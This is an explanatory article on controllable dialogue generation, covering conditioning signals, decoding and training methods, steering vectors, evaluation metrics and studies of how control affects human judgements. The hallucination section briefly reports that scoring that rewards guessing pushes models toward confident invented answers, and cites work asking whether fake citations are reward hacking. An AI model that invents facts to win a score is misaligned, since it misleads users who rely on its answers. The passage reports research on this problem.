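# Controllable dialogue generation: steering replies with dialogue acts, topics and external knowledge

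## How a dialogue model writes a reply and what a conditioning signal is

A dialogue model is a computer program that reads a conversation and writes the next turn. In controllable dialogue generation, the program also receives another input, such as an instruction to ask a question, a topic, or an encyclopedia paragraph to draw on, so that a designer or user can steer the reply.

Ni, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, sort dialogue systems into task-oriented ones, which do things like book tables and tickets, and open-domain ones, which chat without a fixed task. They describe both as a mapping from a user's message to a reply and note that many systems add a source of external knowledge to the input. Adding knowledge is a simple form of control because it can change the reply to the same conversation.

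### One word at a time

A dialogue model builds its reply in steps. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, the program picks one, and the model computes again with that word added to the text. This goes on until the program picks a special marker that means "end of reply". (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do here.)

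Write x for the dialogue context, meaning the turns of the conversation so far, and y for a reply of m words. The probability of the whole reply is then a product, as Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, set it out:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a model gives "Sounds" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "good" 0.5 as the next, and the end marker 0.6 after that, the reply "Sounds good" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. Programs use different methods to choose the words. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps several partial replies as it goes and returns the reply with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws each word at random, in proportion to its probability.

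A conditioning signal, written c, is any extra input meant to shape the next reply. It enters every factor of the product:

p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) × p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, c, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2020) show this shift partway through a sentence in *A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation*. Their context asks about the education of a new faculty member called Sam, and the reply so far reads "Sam just graduated from University of". Given only this text, the model spread its probability about evenly over well-known American state names. When they added a short biography mentioning universities in China, Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, the model ranked places by what the biography contained. Adding the word "Canada" as another signal moved it towards the intended answer. Wu and colleagues supplied the signals as extra text and trained the model on examples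 in this format; other methods leave the model unchanged and adjust the word scores while it writes.

### One message, four replies

Suppose someone writes: "I've just moved into a flat with a balcony, and I want to grow tomatoes." Here are four invented replies.

| Signal | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | That sounds great. |
| Dialogue act: ask a question | How much sun does the balcony get? |
| Topic: cooking | Home-grown ones make a wonderful pasta sauce. |
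| Passage: "The tomato is native to western South America." | Your balcony will have a South American on it: tomatoes come from the west of that continent. |

A dialogue act is the function of an utterance, such as asking, informing, acknowledging or changing the subject. It determines what the reply does but not what it is about, so a question about the neighbours would have followed the signal just as well. A topic leaves the function open, so the cooking reply could have been a question, a tip or a complaint. A grounding passage is external text that supplies facts for the reply and that a reader can check the reply against. Designers can combine all of these signals. A working system also needs a component, called the dialogue policy, that decides which signal to send at each turn.

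### Why early chatbots were dull

Without a signal, the neural chatbots of the mid-2010s tended to give replies like "I think so" and "I don't know". Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For "How old are you?", the model's top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero means more probable). "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64.

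Frequency explains some of this, since 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data contain "I don't know", which is a lot for one phrase. The rest comes from specific answers splitting the probability among themselves. If 90 people in 100 answer the question with their age, spread evenly over 60 different ages, and the other 10 say "I don't know", then each age has a probability of 1.5% and "I don't know" has 10%. A program that searches for the most probable reply will therefore return "I don't know".

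*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) approaches the same problem by working backwards from the reply to the question. "I don't know" can follow almost any question, so the question is hard to guess from the reply alone. Li and colleagues used this idea to define a new score for candidate replies, log p(y | x) − λ log p(y), where x is the question and y is the reply. The second term lowers the score of replies that are likely in any conversation, and λ sets by how much.

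In 2020 Wu and colleagues wrote that blandness "may no longer present a challenge", thanks to larger models and better ways of picking words. That has held up fairly well for single replies, but not across many. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that a model tends to repeat itself from one answer to the next, and that different models produce strikingly similar answers. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies by people and models to posts asking for emotional support. Raters found the models' replies more empathic, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 against 3.71 for the human ones. Yet 83–90% of the model replies (60–83% in a second sample) matched one template, which is hard to notice in a single reply. It opens by paraphrasing the post and validating the writer's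 feelings, then moves to advice and information. In the first sample, no model asked a question in more than 11% of its replies.

Training on human preferences may add to this sameness, because annotators tend to prefer conventional answers even among equally correct ones, according to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). The sameness is not universal, however, as the same paper reports that some models produce more varied text on some datasets than the text they should resemble.

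### From dull to invented

Fluent models introduced a different problem. By 2020, Wu and colleagues were describing replies that were specific and human-like but contained some false details. This is usually called hallucination. In work with grounding passages, the term means a claim that the source neither states nor implies, even if the claim is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it more narrowly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, to mean plausible falsehoods.

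In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn from its training text that a date follows a question about a birthday, because that pattern is common, but no pattern links a particular person to a particular date. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive that the hallucination rate after the initial training on text should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess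 can only help the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which also discourages admitting ignorance. It is harder to tell how much hallucination comes from missing knowledge and how much from these incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment.

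The reply "I don't know" made the chatbots of 2015 tedious, but it is correct when a user asks for a birthday the model has no record of.

Specifying a dialogue act or a topic does little to stop a model from making up facts, since a reply can perform the requested act and stay on topic with invented information. A grounding passage at least gives the model the facts it needs.

### How researchers score replies

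Several common measures compare the model with a reference reply, meaning the reply a human actually gave at that point in the conversation.

- **Perplexity** is exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)), computed on the words of the reference reply. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. Lower is better.
- **BLEU** counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the model's reply also occur in the reference, with a penalty for replies that are too short.
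- **Word-overlap F1** looks at single words. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply.
- **Distinct-n** is the number of different n-word sequences in a model's output divided by the total number of words, so it measures variety and needs no reference. On film dialogue, the new score of Li and colleagues raised distinct-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066.
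- **Control accuracy** is the share of replies that show the property the signal asked for.
- **Human rating** is a person's score, often from 1 to 5, for whatever the experimenter asks about.

Overlap measures can give good replies low scores, as the balcony example shows. Suppose the reference is "Does the balcony get any sun?" The reply "Does it get much sun?" has five words and shares three of them with the six-word reference, so its F1 is 0.55. "Which kind will you plant?" is an equally good question but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. When Wu and colleagues held back one human reply from each set and scored it against the others, the human replies scored a BLEU of only 2.56%.

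Control accuracy is itself measured with error, because a classifier usually judges whether replies match their signals. In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) sorted generated replies into four dialogue acts with a classifier that was right 80.6% of the time on its own test data, so a control accuracy of 71% measured this way includes a fair number of the classifier's mistakes. They also asked three experts to rate separately whether a reply matched its signal, whether it was interesting and whether it made sense. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) asked people only how much they had liked a chat after it ended. None of these ratings measures whether the model's replies were true.

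### Signals that give the answer away

Every test conversation needs a signal, and an easy way to get one is to derive it from the reference reply. If the human asked a question in that reply, the signal is "ask a question". This is called an oracle signal. A deployed system has no reference reply, so it must use a predicted signal, which it chooses from the context alone. Testing with oracle signals is a fair way to find out whether a model can follow a signal, but it greatly overestimates how well the whole system will converse, because the input already contains part of the answer.

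Dinan and colleagues measured the leak using Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations they built in which one speaker could choose a Wikipedia sentence before each reply. On familiar topics, a model with no passages scored an F1 of 17.8. A model that selected a sentence and wrote the reply in a single network scored 35.5 when it received the human's sentence (the oracle test) and 16.9 when it had to choose for itself (the realistic test). Passages appear to double the score in the oracle test, but in the realistic test this model does slightly worse than the one without them. Another design, with a separately trained selector, scored 30.6 and 18.9 on the same tests, so which design scores higher depends on the test. Even the best selector picked the human's sentence only about a quarter of the time.

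Wu and colleagues' oracle signals leaked words directly from the human's reply, because they were phrases of up to five words that occurred in both the reply and the source document. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these phrases give away much of the reply. With the oracle phrases and the matching source sentences, BLEU rose from 0.55% to 3.26%. With phrases from an automatic predictor, it went from 1.31% to 1.26%. The second pair of figures uses several reference replies per context, so only the change within each pair means much. The predicted phrases still helped in ways BLEU did not measure, since human judges picked the fully automatic system as the most informative and relevant in 32% of cases, against 20–21% for the model without signals.

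An oracle test overstates a system's performance more when the system's predictor is worse. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with a Unified Knowledge Representation* (2021) mixed correct and retrieved film information, varying the correct share in steps of 20 percentage points, and found that scores rose linearly with that share.

Newer systems still do worse when they have to find their own passages. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) tested large language models on long conversations about documents. Automated judges scored GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 0.73 when it was given passages that annotators had marked as relevant and at 0.66 when the passages came from a search engine.

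Dialogue acts are also hard to predict. In *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, to name the three most likely next acts out of 60 in role-played German counselling sessions. Its three choices included the actual next act 25.4% of the time, compared with 31.5% for predictions based only on a table of which acts tend to follow which.

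Rudolph and colleagues stress that some of those misses are not really errors, because several next acts are often equally reasonable and the transcript records only one. The same is true of choosing passages. In one example from *Reason first, then respond* (2021), the human's chosen sentence jumps from blue skies to the film *Blue Skies*. In another, the model's choice answers a question about genius better than the human's did. An oracle signal is a convenient standard but sometimes a poor one, because it records only what one person happened to do.

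### Obedient, good, true

If we give the model in the balcony example the signal "ask a question", it writes "What do you think about that?" This is a question, so control accuracy is perfect, but the person with the tomato plants has nothing to say in response.

If we change the signal to "inform", the model writes, "You'll be in good company. It was illegal to grow tomatoes in Britain until 1820, and people hid the plants behind geraniums on their balconies." This reply also follows its signal, and most people would prefer it to the other one, but Britain never had such a law.

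## Methods for making a reply follow a signal

A designer can train the model on labelled conversations, adjust its word scores during generation, change the network's internal values, or add the signal to the input text. The choice affects how much computation each reply takes and how control can fail.

### Training on labelled replies

Conditional training starts from conversations in which every reply carries a label, such as "question" or "statement". The label goes into the model's input along with the context, and training then lowers the usual loss for a reply of m words:

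loss = −(1/m) Σ log p(yₖ | x, c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word the human used. Suppose a reply labelled "question" begins with "Do". If the model gives "Do" a probability of 0.3, that word adds −log 0.3 = 1.20 to the sum, while a probability of 0.6 would add only 0.51. Questions begin with "Do" far more often than statements do, so the model can lower its loss by making "Do" more probable after the label "question" than after "statement". The loss does not measure whether the finished reply is a question, so the model learns to use the label only as far as the label helps it predict words.

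In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews". The source of a text can serve as its label, so they did not have to label the data by hand. Given the words "A knife" and the code "Horror", the trained model wrote a scene with a weeping spider. With the code "Reviews", it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0. CTRL continues any text and is not a chatbot, but the same technique works for replies. The designer has to fix the codes before training, which is a drawback because training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

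See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, controlled how often a chat model asks questions over a whole conversation. They labelled replies automatically by looking for a question mark, then sorted the training examples into eleven groups, in which 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the replies contained a question. The model received the group as input and learned to match its rate. Because the model chooses when to ask, the system needs no separate policy for that. This method, called conditional training, did not work for controlling repetition, because the training conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from.

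### A hidden variable in place of a label

Labels cover only the features that people chose to label. In *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) trained a model to learn its own signal. Their conditional variational autoencoder has a hidden variable z, a list of 200 numbers meant to represent whatever the context leaves open, such as the speaker's hobbies or intentions. A "prior" network draws a z that is plausible for the context, and a decoder writes the reply from the context and z. Different draws can give different replies, even if the decoder always picks the most probable word.

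The training data contains replies but no values of z. A third network, the recognition network, therefore reads both the context and the human's reply and proposes a distribution of values, q(z | x, y). Training then maximises

E[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

The reconstruction term on the left is an average over values of z sampled from the recognition network's distribution. It is high when the decoder can reproduce the human's reply. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far that distribution is from the prior's. If, for one of the 200 numbers, both networks give bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, the divergence for that number is 2²/2 = 2. It is zero if the curves coincide.

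Without the KL term, the recognition network could encode the whole reply in z. The decoder would then fail in a real conversation, where the recognition network has no reply to read. The same leak inflates scores in tests that use oracle signals. The whole expression never exceeds log p(y | x), so raising it raises a lower bound on the probability of the human's reply.

Training often drives the KL term to zero. A decoder that writes word by word can predict much of each word from the words before it, so it can manage without z. The recognition network then copies the prior, and z carries no information about the reply. Zhao and colleagues countered this by phasing in the KL term over the first 10,000 training batches. They also trained the model to predict which words the reply contained, in any order, from z and the context, without seeing the preceding words. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning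 Strategies in Language Models* (2026) still lists the problem as a known weakness of such models.

A hidden variable z adds variety but offers little control, because nobody knows which of its 200 numbers to change to get a question. Zhao and colleagues therefore built another version in which a network predicts a dialogue act from z and the context x, and the decoder receives that act as well. An added term in the training objective, log p(act | x, z), rewards correct predictions. This version can output its predicted act along with the reply. They trained it on telephone conversations labelled mostly by an automatic tagger, which chose among 42 acts with 77.3% accuracy.

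In *V-VAE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the hidden variable a list of traits written in words, including a catchphrase, a tone, a hobby and the relationship between the speakers. A large language model fills in the list from each training conversation. If a conversation gives no evidence for a trait, the program draws a value at random from those found elsewhere in the data. Because the recognition step is fixed, training drops the KL term and uses only the reconstruction term.

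When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-7B, a small Chinese model, with persona details attached, it used its catchphrase in 50.8% of replies, compared with 8.6% of human replies. Training with randomly sampled traits reduced this to 9.7%, but it also reduced emoji use too far, to 2.9% compared with 6.4% for humans. The model probably overused the catchphrase because the training data included it as a trait only beside replies that contained it, which taught the model to use it every time. A high control accuracy would have hidden this fault, because the model was following its signal much more often than a person would.

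### Adding to the word scores

Weighted decoding leaves the trained model alone. At each step, the program gives every candidate word a score:

score(word) = log p(word | x, text so far) + Σ wᵢfᵢ(word)

Each feature fᵢ measures some property of the word, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that property counts. Suppose "I", "Do" and "What" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the first word of a reply. Their logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. See and colleagues used a feature that equals 1 for a question mark and for question words such as "what" and "how", and 0 for everything else. A weight of 2 raises the score of "What" to −0.30, above that of "I". "Do" can begin a question just as well, but it is not on the list of question words, so its score stays at −1.20.

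The feature scores single words, but whether an utterance is a question depends on the whole utterance. A negative weight on question words also discourages statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a large positive weight can produce "What???????". See and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded rare words to make replies less bland. In reply to a law student, a weight of 3 gave a sensible question about how long the person had been studying. A weight of 7 gave "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of 10 gave only fragments. The weight at which replies became nonsense varied between conversations, so no single weight was safe for all of them.

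### Guiding the choice with a classifier

Classifier guidance replaces the word list with a program that estimates whether the reply will have the requested property. Bayes' rule shows how to combine that estimate with the model's own probabilities. For a candidate word,

p(word | x, c) = p(word | x) × p(c | x, word) / p(c | x)

where every term also depends on the text written so far. The divisor p(c | x) is the same for every candidate, so the program can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1. With an exponent λ for the control strength, this becomes

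p(word | x, c) ∝ p(word | x) × p(c | text so far)^λ

where "text so far" now includes the candidate word. Setting λ to 0 gives back the original model, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule.

For the same three opening words, a classifier might estimate the chance of a question as 0.1 after "I", 0.8 after "Do" and 0.9 after "What". With λ = 1, the products are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.39, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

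| First word | Model | Classifier | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Do | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| What | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

At λ = 10, "What" scores higher than "Do", although the model gives "Do" three times the probability and the classifier favors "What" only slightly. This does little harm at the start of a sentence, where both words are possible, but in the middle of one it leads the program to choose words that break the grammar or have nothing to do with the conversation.

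Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained such a classifier to judge unfinished text. They cut each training text after every word and gave all the fragments the label of the complete text, so the classifier learned to predict that label from a fragment. When they steered a model towards the topic of space, it wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The topic words they had supplied included "Earth" but not "ship", which helped set up a sentence where "Earth" fitted naturally. Prediction matters even more for rhyme, because the earlier words have to make a suitable last word possible. FUDGE completed 44% of couplets with the right metre, rhyme and ending, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model.

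Yang and Klein also used GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, to generate 420 short passages on seven topics. In side-by-side comparisons, people judged 75% of the FUDGE passages to be on topic, against 49% for weighted decoding with a word list. FUDGE also scored 4.21 out of 5 for fluency, against 2.50. Yang and Klein kept the control strength at 1 because any other value departs from Bayes' rule. They warn that some outputs will lack the requested property, since the classifier makes mistakes and, to save time, scores only the model's 200 most probable next words.

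### Varying the strength from word to word

Most later systems tune λ, but a fixed value steers every word with equal strength. After "I look forward", the next word is almost certainly "to", so steering there can only make the reply worse. Shin and colleagues therefore vary the strength with entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few words have most of the probability and high when many are plausible. In DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on Reddit discussions, they measured an average entropy of 3.0 for prepositions and 4.8 for nouns.

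ECO decoding raises the model's probabilities and the classifier's probabilities to separate exponents, each equal to 1 + 1/(1 + entropy). It recalculates both exponents for every word and multiplies the classifier's exponent by λ. An entropy of 0 gives an exponent of 2, an entropy of 1 gives 1.5, and a very high entropy gives almost 1. The more certain of the two therefore has more influence on the next word. For example, if the model gives "to" a very high probability and the classifier's probabilities are nearly even, ECO decoding chooses "to".

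To compare methods fairly, Shin and colleagues tuned λ until the replies were as grammatical as those of the unsteered model, then measured control accuracy. On a collection of everyday English conversations, ECO decoding raised FUDGE's accuracy from 41.1% to 46.4% for dialogue acts and from 77.0% to 81.0% for emotions. It raised the accuracy of Director, which builds the classifier into the language model, from 71.0% to 71.6% for dialogue acts and from 79.9% to 82.8% for emotions. The entropy calculation added at most 1.5% to the time per word.

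In one test with a larger model, Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was released by Meta in 2023, accuracy for emotions barely rose, from 75.4% to 75.7%. The gains were bigger when the same model had to express an emotion and perform an act together in conversations about bookings. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.8% for the emotion and from 23.9% to 28.9% for the act, which is still poor with only four acts to choose from. Human experts gave higher marks to the ECO version of Director. For dialogue acts, their rating of whether replies made sense rose from 2.78 to 3.36 out of 5, though they saw only ten conversations for each act.

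### Changing the numbers inside the network

A neural network computes its word probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) also combines a language model with a classifier, but uses the classifier to change the activations. Before generating each word, PPLM estimates from the activations how likely the text is to have the requested property. It then computes a gradient, the direction of change that would raise this estimate fastest, and moves the stored activations a small step that way. After three to ten such steps, the model computes its word probabilities from the altered activations.

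Without a limit on the changes, this process soon produces nonsense that scores well with the classifier. To limit this, PPLM penalises changes that take the word probabilities far from their original values. It then mixes the altered and original probabilities, making each word's final probability proportional to altered^γ × original^(1−γ), with γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. When Dathathri and colleagues asked for a negative tone, a text that began "The potato" continued "is a pretty bad idea". When they asked for a positive tone, it became an introduction to a family recipe.

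All these steps take time. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) and measured 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics card, or about 25 minutes for a ten-token reply. Part of that is due to the set-up, since Yang and Klein's PPLM runs took less than a second per token, or a few hours for 420 passages of 80 tokens. FUDGE did the same job in 15 minutes.

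Madotto and colleagues avoided the delay by running PPLM in advance. They collected PPLM's replies for each style or topic and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra layers that adds less than 1.5% to the model's parameters. This is conditional training on synthetic examples, with a separate adapter in place of each label. It cut generation time to 0.123 seconds per token. An independent classifier detected the requested style or topic in 70.0% of the adapter replies, compared with 49.5% for PPLM. However, the adapters relied on a small set of words, such as "horrible" and "terrible" for a negative tone. When the conversation left few suitable replies, theirs could sound abrupt and out of place.

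Newer work on activations mostly computes the direction of change once and reuses it. A researcher runs the model on contrasting prompts, for instance cheerful and gloomy ones, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector v. While the model writes, the program changes the activations h at a chosen layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If cheerful prompts gave average activations of (2, 1) and gloomy ones (1, 3), the vector would be (1, −2), and with α = 0.5 the activations (4, 4) would become (4.5, 3). Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the operation is still a single addition per token, which costs almost nothing next to PPLM's repeated gradients.

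Research on steering vectors covers manner more than conversational moves. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, all of which are personas, personality traits, public figures, styles and formats, or kinds of misbehaviour. Most earlier studies covered only a few traits or one narrow use, according to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026). The constant push of a steering vector suits tone, which can affect every word of a reply. Asking a question depends on how the sentence is built and where it ends, so success with tone does not show that a vector could produce questions on demand.

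According to findings cited in *VSPO* (2026), a steering vector's effect also depends heavily on how the researcher built it, which layer receives it and how large α is, and a vector for one trait may shift others too. Adding several vectors at once makes these problems worse. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes this to interference, in which the shift from one vector distorts the activations that the next one acts on.

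### Instructions and examples

With a large language model, the signal can be an ordinary sentence, such as "Reply with a question". Training a model on many instructions and suitable answers amounts to conditional training with sentences as labels, so a designer can request things nobody defined in advance. The prompt can also include example requests with good responses. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting with an instruction alone zero-shot prompting.

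Shin and colleagues tried the zero-shot approach on Llama 2, which expressed the requested emotion in 76.3% of replies and performed the requested act in 40.1%. They conclude that methods which adjust word scores are more useful, because Director reached 71.6% on acts with a version of DialoGPT about one-fortieth the size. But for emotions, the instruction did slightly better than Director and ECO decoding did on the same Llama 2 (75.7%), and it needed no classifier. Llama 2 is also an old model, so its low figure for acts is weak evidence about current ones.

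Instructions are harder to follow when the requested reply does not match the tone and content of earlier turns. If a tutor has used difficult English for ten turns and the designer now wants simple English, all the tutor's earlier turns are examples of the wrong level. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding instructions to the conversation history. A scoring model measures the difficulty of each earlier turn, and the program inserts an instruction before that turn asking for the measured level. The difficult turns then follow requests for difficult English, so they serve as examples of following instructions.

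Kogan and colleagues tested this with a Gemini model acting as an English tutor. They wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns, used half as examples and half for testing, and requested replies at each of the six levels of the European language scale, from A1 (beginner) to C2. Ordinary few-shot prompting puts one instruction in each example conversation, just before the last turn, so each conversation provides one example. With Retcon, each provides about ten, and the conversation in progress adds more. The errors below are mean squared errors, with neighbouring levels counted as 1 apart. The last column gives their square roots.

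| Prompt | Squared error | In levels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.621 | 1.27 |
| Retcon, no example conversations | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Few-shot, best result | 0.659 | 0.81 |
| Retcon, best result | 0.544 | 0.74 |

Retcon helped most when the designer had no example conversations to offer, and it did modestly better than good few-shot prompting. The number of examples cannot fully explain this advantage, because few-shot prompting with 100 examples still had an error of about 0.7. Retcon also packs the examples closer together and places some of them right before the new request, but Kogan and colleagues have not yet tested these effects separately.

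The same scoring model produced the inserted levels and scored the replies, so some of the improvement may come from Gemini learning patterns specific to the scorer. The test covered only one task and one model, using prewritten English conversations. A live system has to run the scoring model during the conversation, which is easy if the signal is "contains a question" and much harder if it is an emotion.

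### Rules that choose the label

Retcon takes the requested level as given, so a separate method has to choose it at every turn. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, used an ontology, a set of formal definitions from which a program can draw conclusions. One of their rules sets the tutor's level to the highest one the user has shown so far. The ontology turns that level into a label, and the model has to write a reply that fits it. To teach models the labels, they fine-tuned seven open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on utterances with the label written both before and after the text.

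The rules always produce the right label, but the models often missed it. After training, they matched the requested language level in 19–26% of replies, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels. The average distance from the requested level, a more informative measure, fell in all seven models, with the largest drop in Llama 3, from 2.42 levels to 1.22. But only three of the trained models did better than 1.5 levels, the average error of a program that always writes at level B1 when all six levels are requested equally often. The classifier that graded the replies was right only 66% of the time. In a task that combined positive, neutral or negative content with emotional or unemotional wording, the best model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 22% to 48%.

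In *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (2026), the same researchers used reinforcement learning instead of labelled conversations. They put a code such as "Polarity: positive" in front of the reply. The model writes several replies to the same request, the ontology and its classifiers score how well each one complies, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Llama 3.1 improved from 42% to 62% on polarity (positive, neutral or negative) and from 18% to 29% on language level. Control of emotional wording went from 50% to 51%, about what a coin toss would give.

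Three people then held practice interviews with the model and noted the tone they perceived in each of its turns. For two of the three, the trained model matched the requested polarity more often than the untrained one, but matched the requested emotional wording less often. Gendron and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the model often opening with polite encouragement like "That's great!", which leads a classifier to label a neutral turn as emotional. Ordinary instructions were enough to move the model through the stages of the interview, from small talk to technical questions to a closing summary, so the special training focused on tone, which instructions alone had not been enough to control.

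### What each method costs

| Method | Retraining | Labelled data | Extra cost per reply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Yes, for each new set of labels | Many labelled replies, though a program can often label them | Almost none | The model ignores a label that was rare or unhelpful in training |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | Yes | None, unless the designer wants named acts | Drawing one z | The decoder ignores z |
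| Weighted decoding | No | None, but someone must define word features | Very small | Repetition or nonsense at high weights |
| FUDGE | Only a small classifier | Labelled texts | Scoring up to 200 candidates per word | Lost fluency when λ is too high |
| PPLM | At most a small classifier | Labelled texts or a word list | Several gradient steps per word | Too slow for live chat |
| Steering vectors | No | Contrasting prompts | One addition per token | Side effects on other traits |
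| Instructions and examples | No | None, or a few examples | A longer prompt | Earlier turns outweigh the instruction |
| Retcon | No, but it needs a scoring model | None, or a few example conversations | A longer prompt and a score for each turn | Errors in the scores become misleading examples |

Access to the model often limits the choice of method before cost does. Instructions and examples require only a prompt. FUDGE and weighted decoding need the model's word probabilities, steering vectors need its activations, and PPLM needs gradients as well. Yang and Klein noted in 2021 that OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did not provide gradients. A designer who uses a company's model over the internet may therefore be limited to changing the prompt.

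## How control changes people's judgement of a conversation

A chatbot can follow a control signal exactly, for example by asking a question in the requested share of replies, and still be tiresome to talk to. Although newer models have long overtaken the small ones they used, See and colleagues showed this by changing one property of a chatbot at a time and asking people about several aspects of the conversation separately.

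### Eight questions about one chat

The experiment used PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers each receive a short list of invented traits, such as "I'm left handed", and get to know each other in character. Paid online workers wrote the roughly 9,000 conversations in its training set. PersonaChat was also the task in ConvAI2, a 2018 competition that scored chatbots with automatic measures and then asked people how much they had enjoyed talking to the chatbots.

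See and colleagues tested 28 versions of their chatbot, with human partners for comparison. More than 100 workers chatted with each version for six turns and then answered eight questions. They rated how much they had enjoyed talking to their partner (engagingness) and whether they thought it was a person or a bot (humanness). They also rated how interesting the conversation was, how much the partner tried to get to know them, how well it listened, how natural its English was, how often it made sense and how much it repeated itself.

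A reply can score well on some of these qualities and badly on others. For example, "I like all kinds of music" is fluent and makes sense but is dull. Most scales ran from 1 to 4, and See and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically because some raters are harsher than others.

### What the controls could and could not do

"What makes a good conversation? How controllable attributes affect human judgments" compares how well conditional training and weighted decoding control repetition, specificity, question-asking and relatedness, meaning how closely a reply connects to the partner's last message.

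Conditional training raised the share of replies with a question mark from 1.4% to 97.7%. When See and colleagues added repetition control, the highest setting reached only 79.7%, because the control penalised any two-word phrase the bot had already used and many questions need "do you" or "what is". Applying the penalty only to finished candidate replies, instead of while the model was writing them, raised the rate to 99.5%.

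To measure relatedness, they converted the reply and the partner's message into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, then compared the lists. With conditional training, the model barely learned to control relatedness. Relatedness depends on both the reply and the message, which made it much harder to learn from labels than a property of the reply alone, such as whether it contains a question mark.

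Weighted decoding could make replies more related to the partner's message by favouring words close to it in meaning. When someone asked the bot whether it often went for coffee, the uncontrolled version said that it did when it was not playing the piano. With a weight of 5, the bot answered "I do, usually at starbucks", and with a weight of 11 it produced a list of drinks.

They measured a reply's specificity by how rare its words were. If c of the R replies in the data contain a word, its rarity is log(R/c), which they rescaled to run from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. Human replies averaged 0.21. Weighted decoding covered 0.11 to 0.40, but the replies at the extremes were full of nonsense. Conditional training covered only 0.15 to 0.25, but its replies were mostly well formed.

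### What people liked

The table gives the adjusted scores for human partners and four versions of the bot. The last two versions also have repetition control.

| Aspect | Human | No control | Less repetition | More questions | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 3.04 | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
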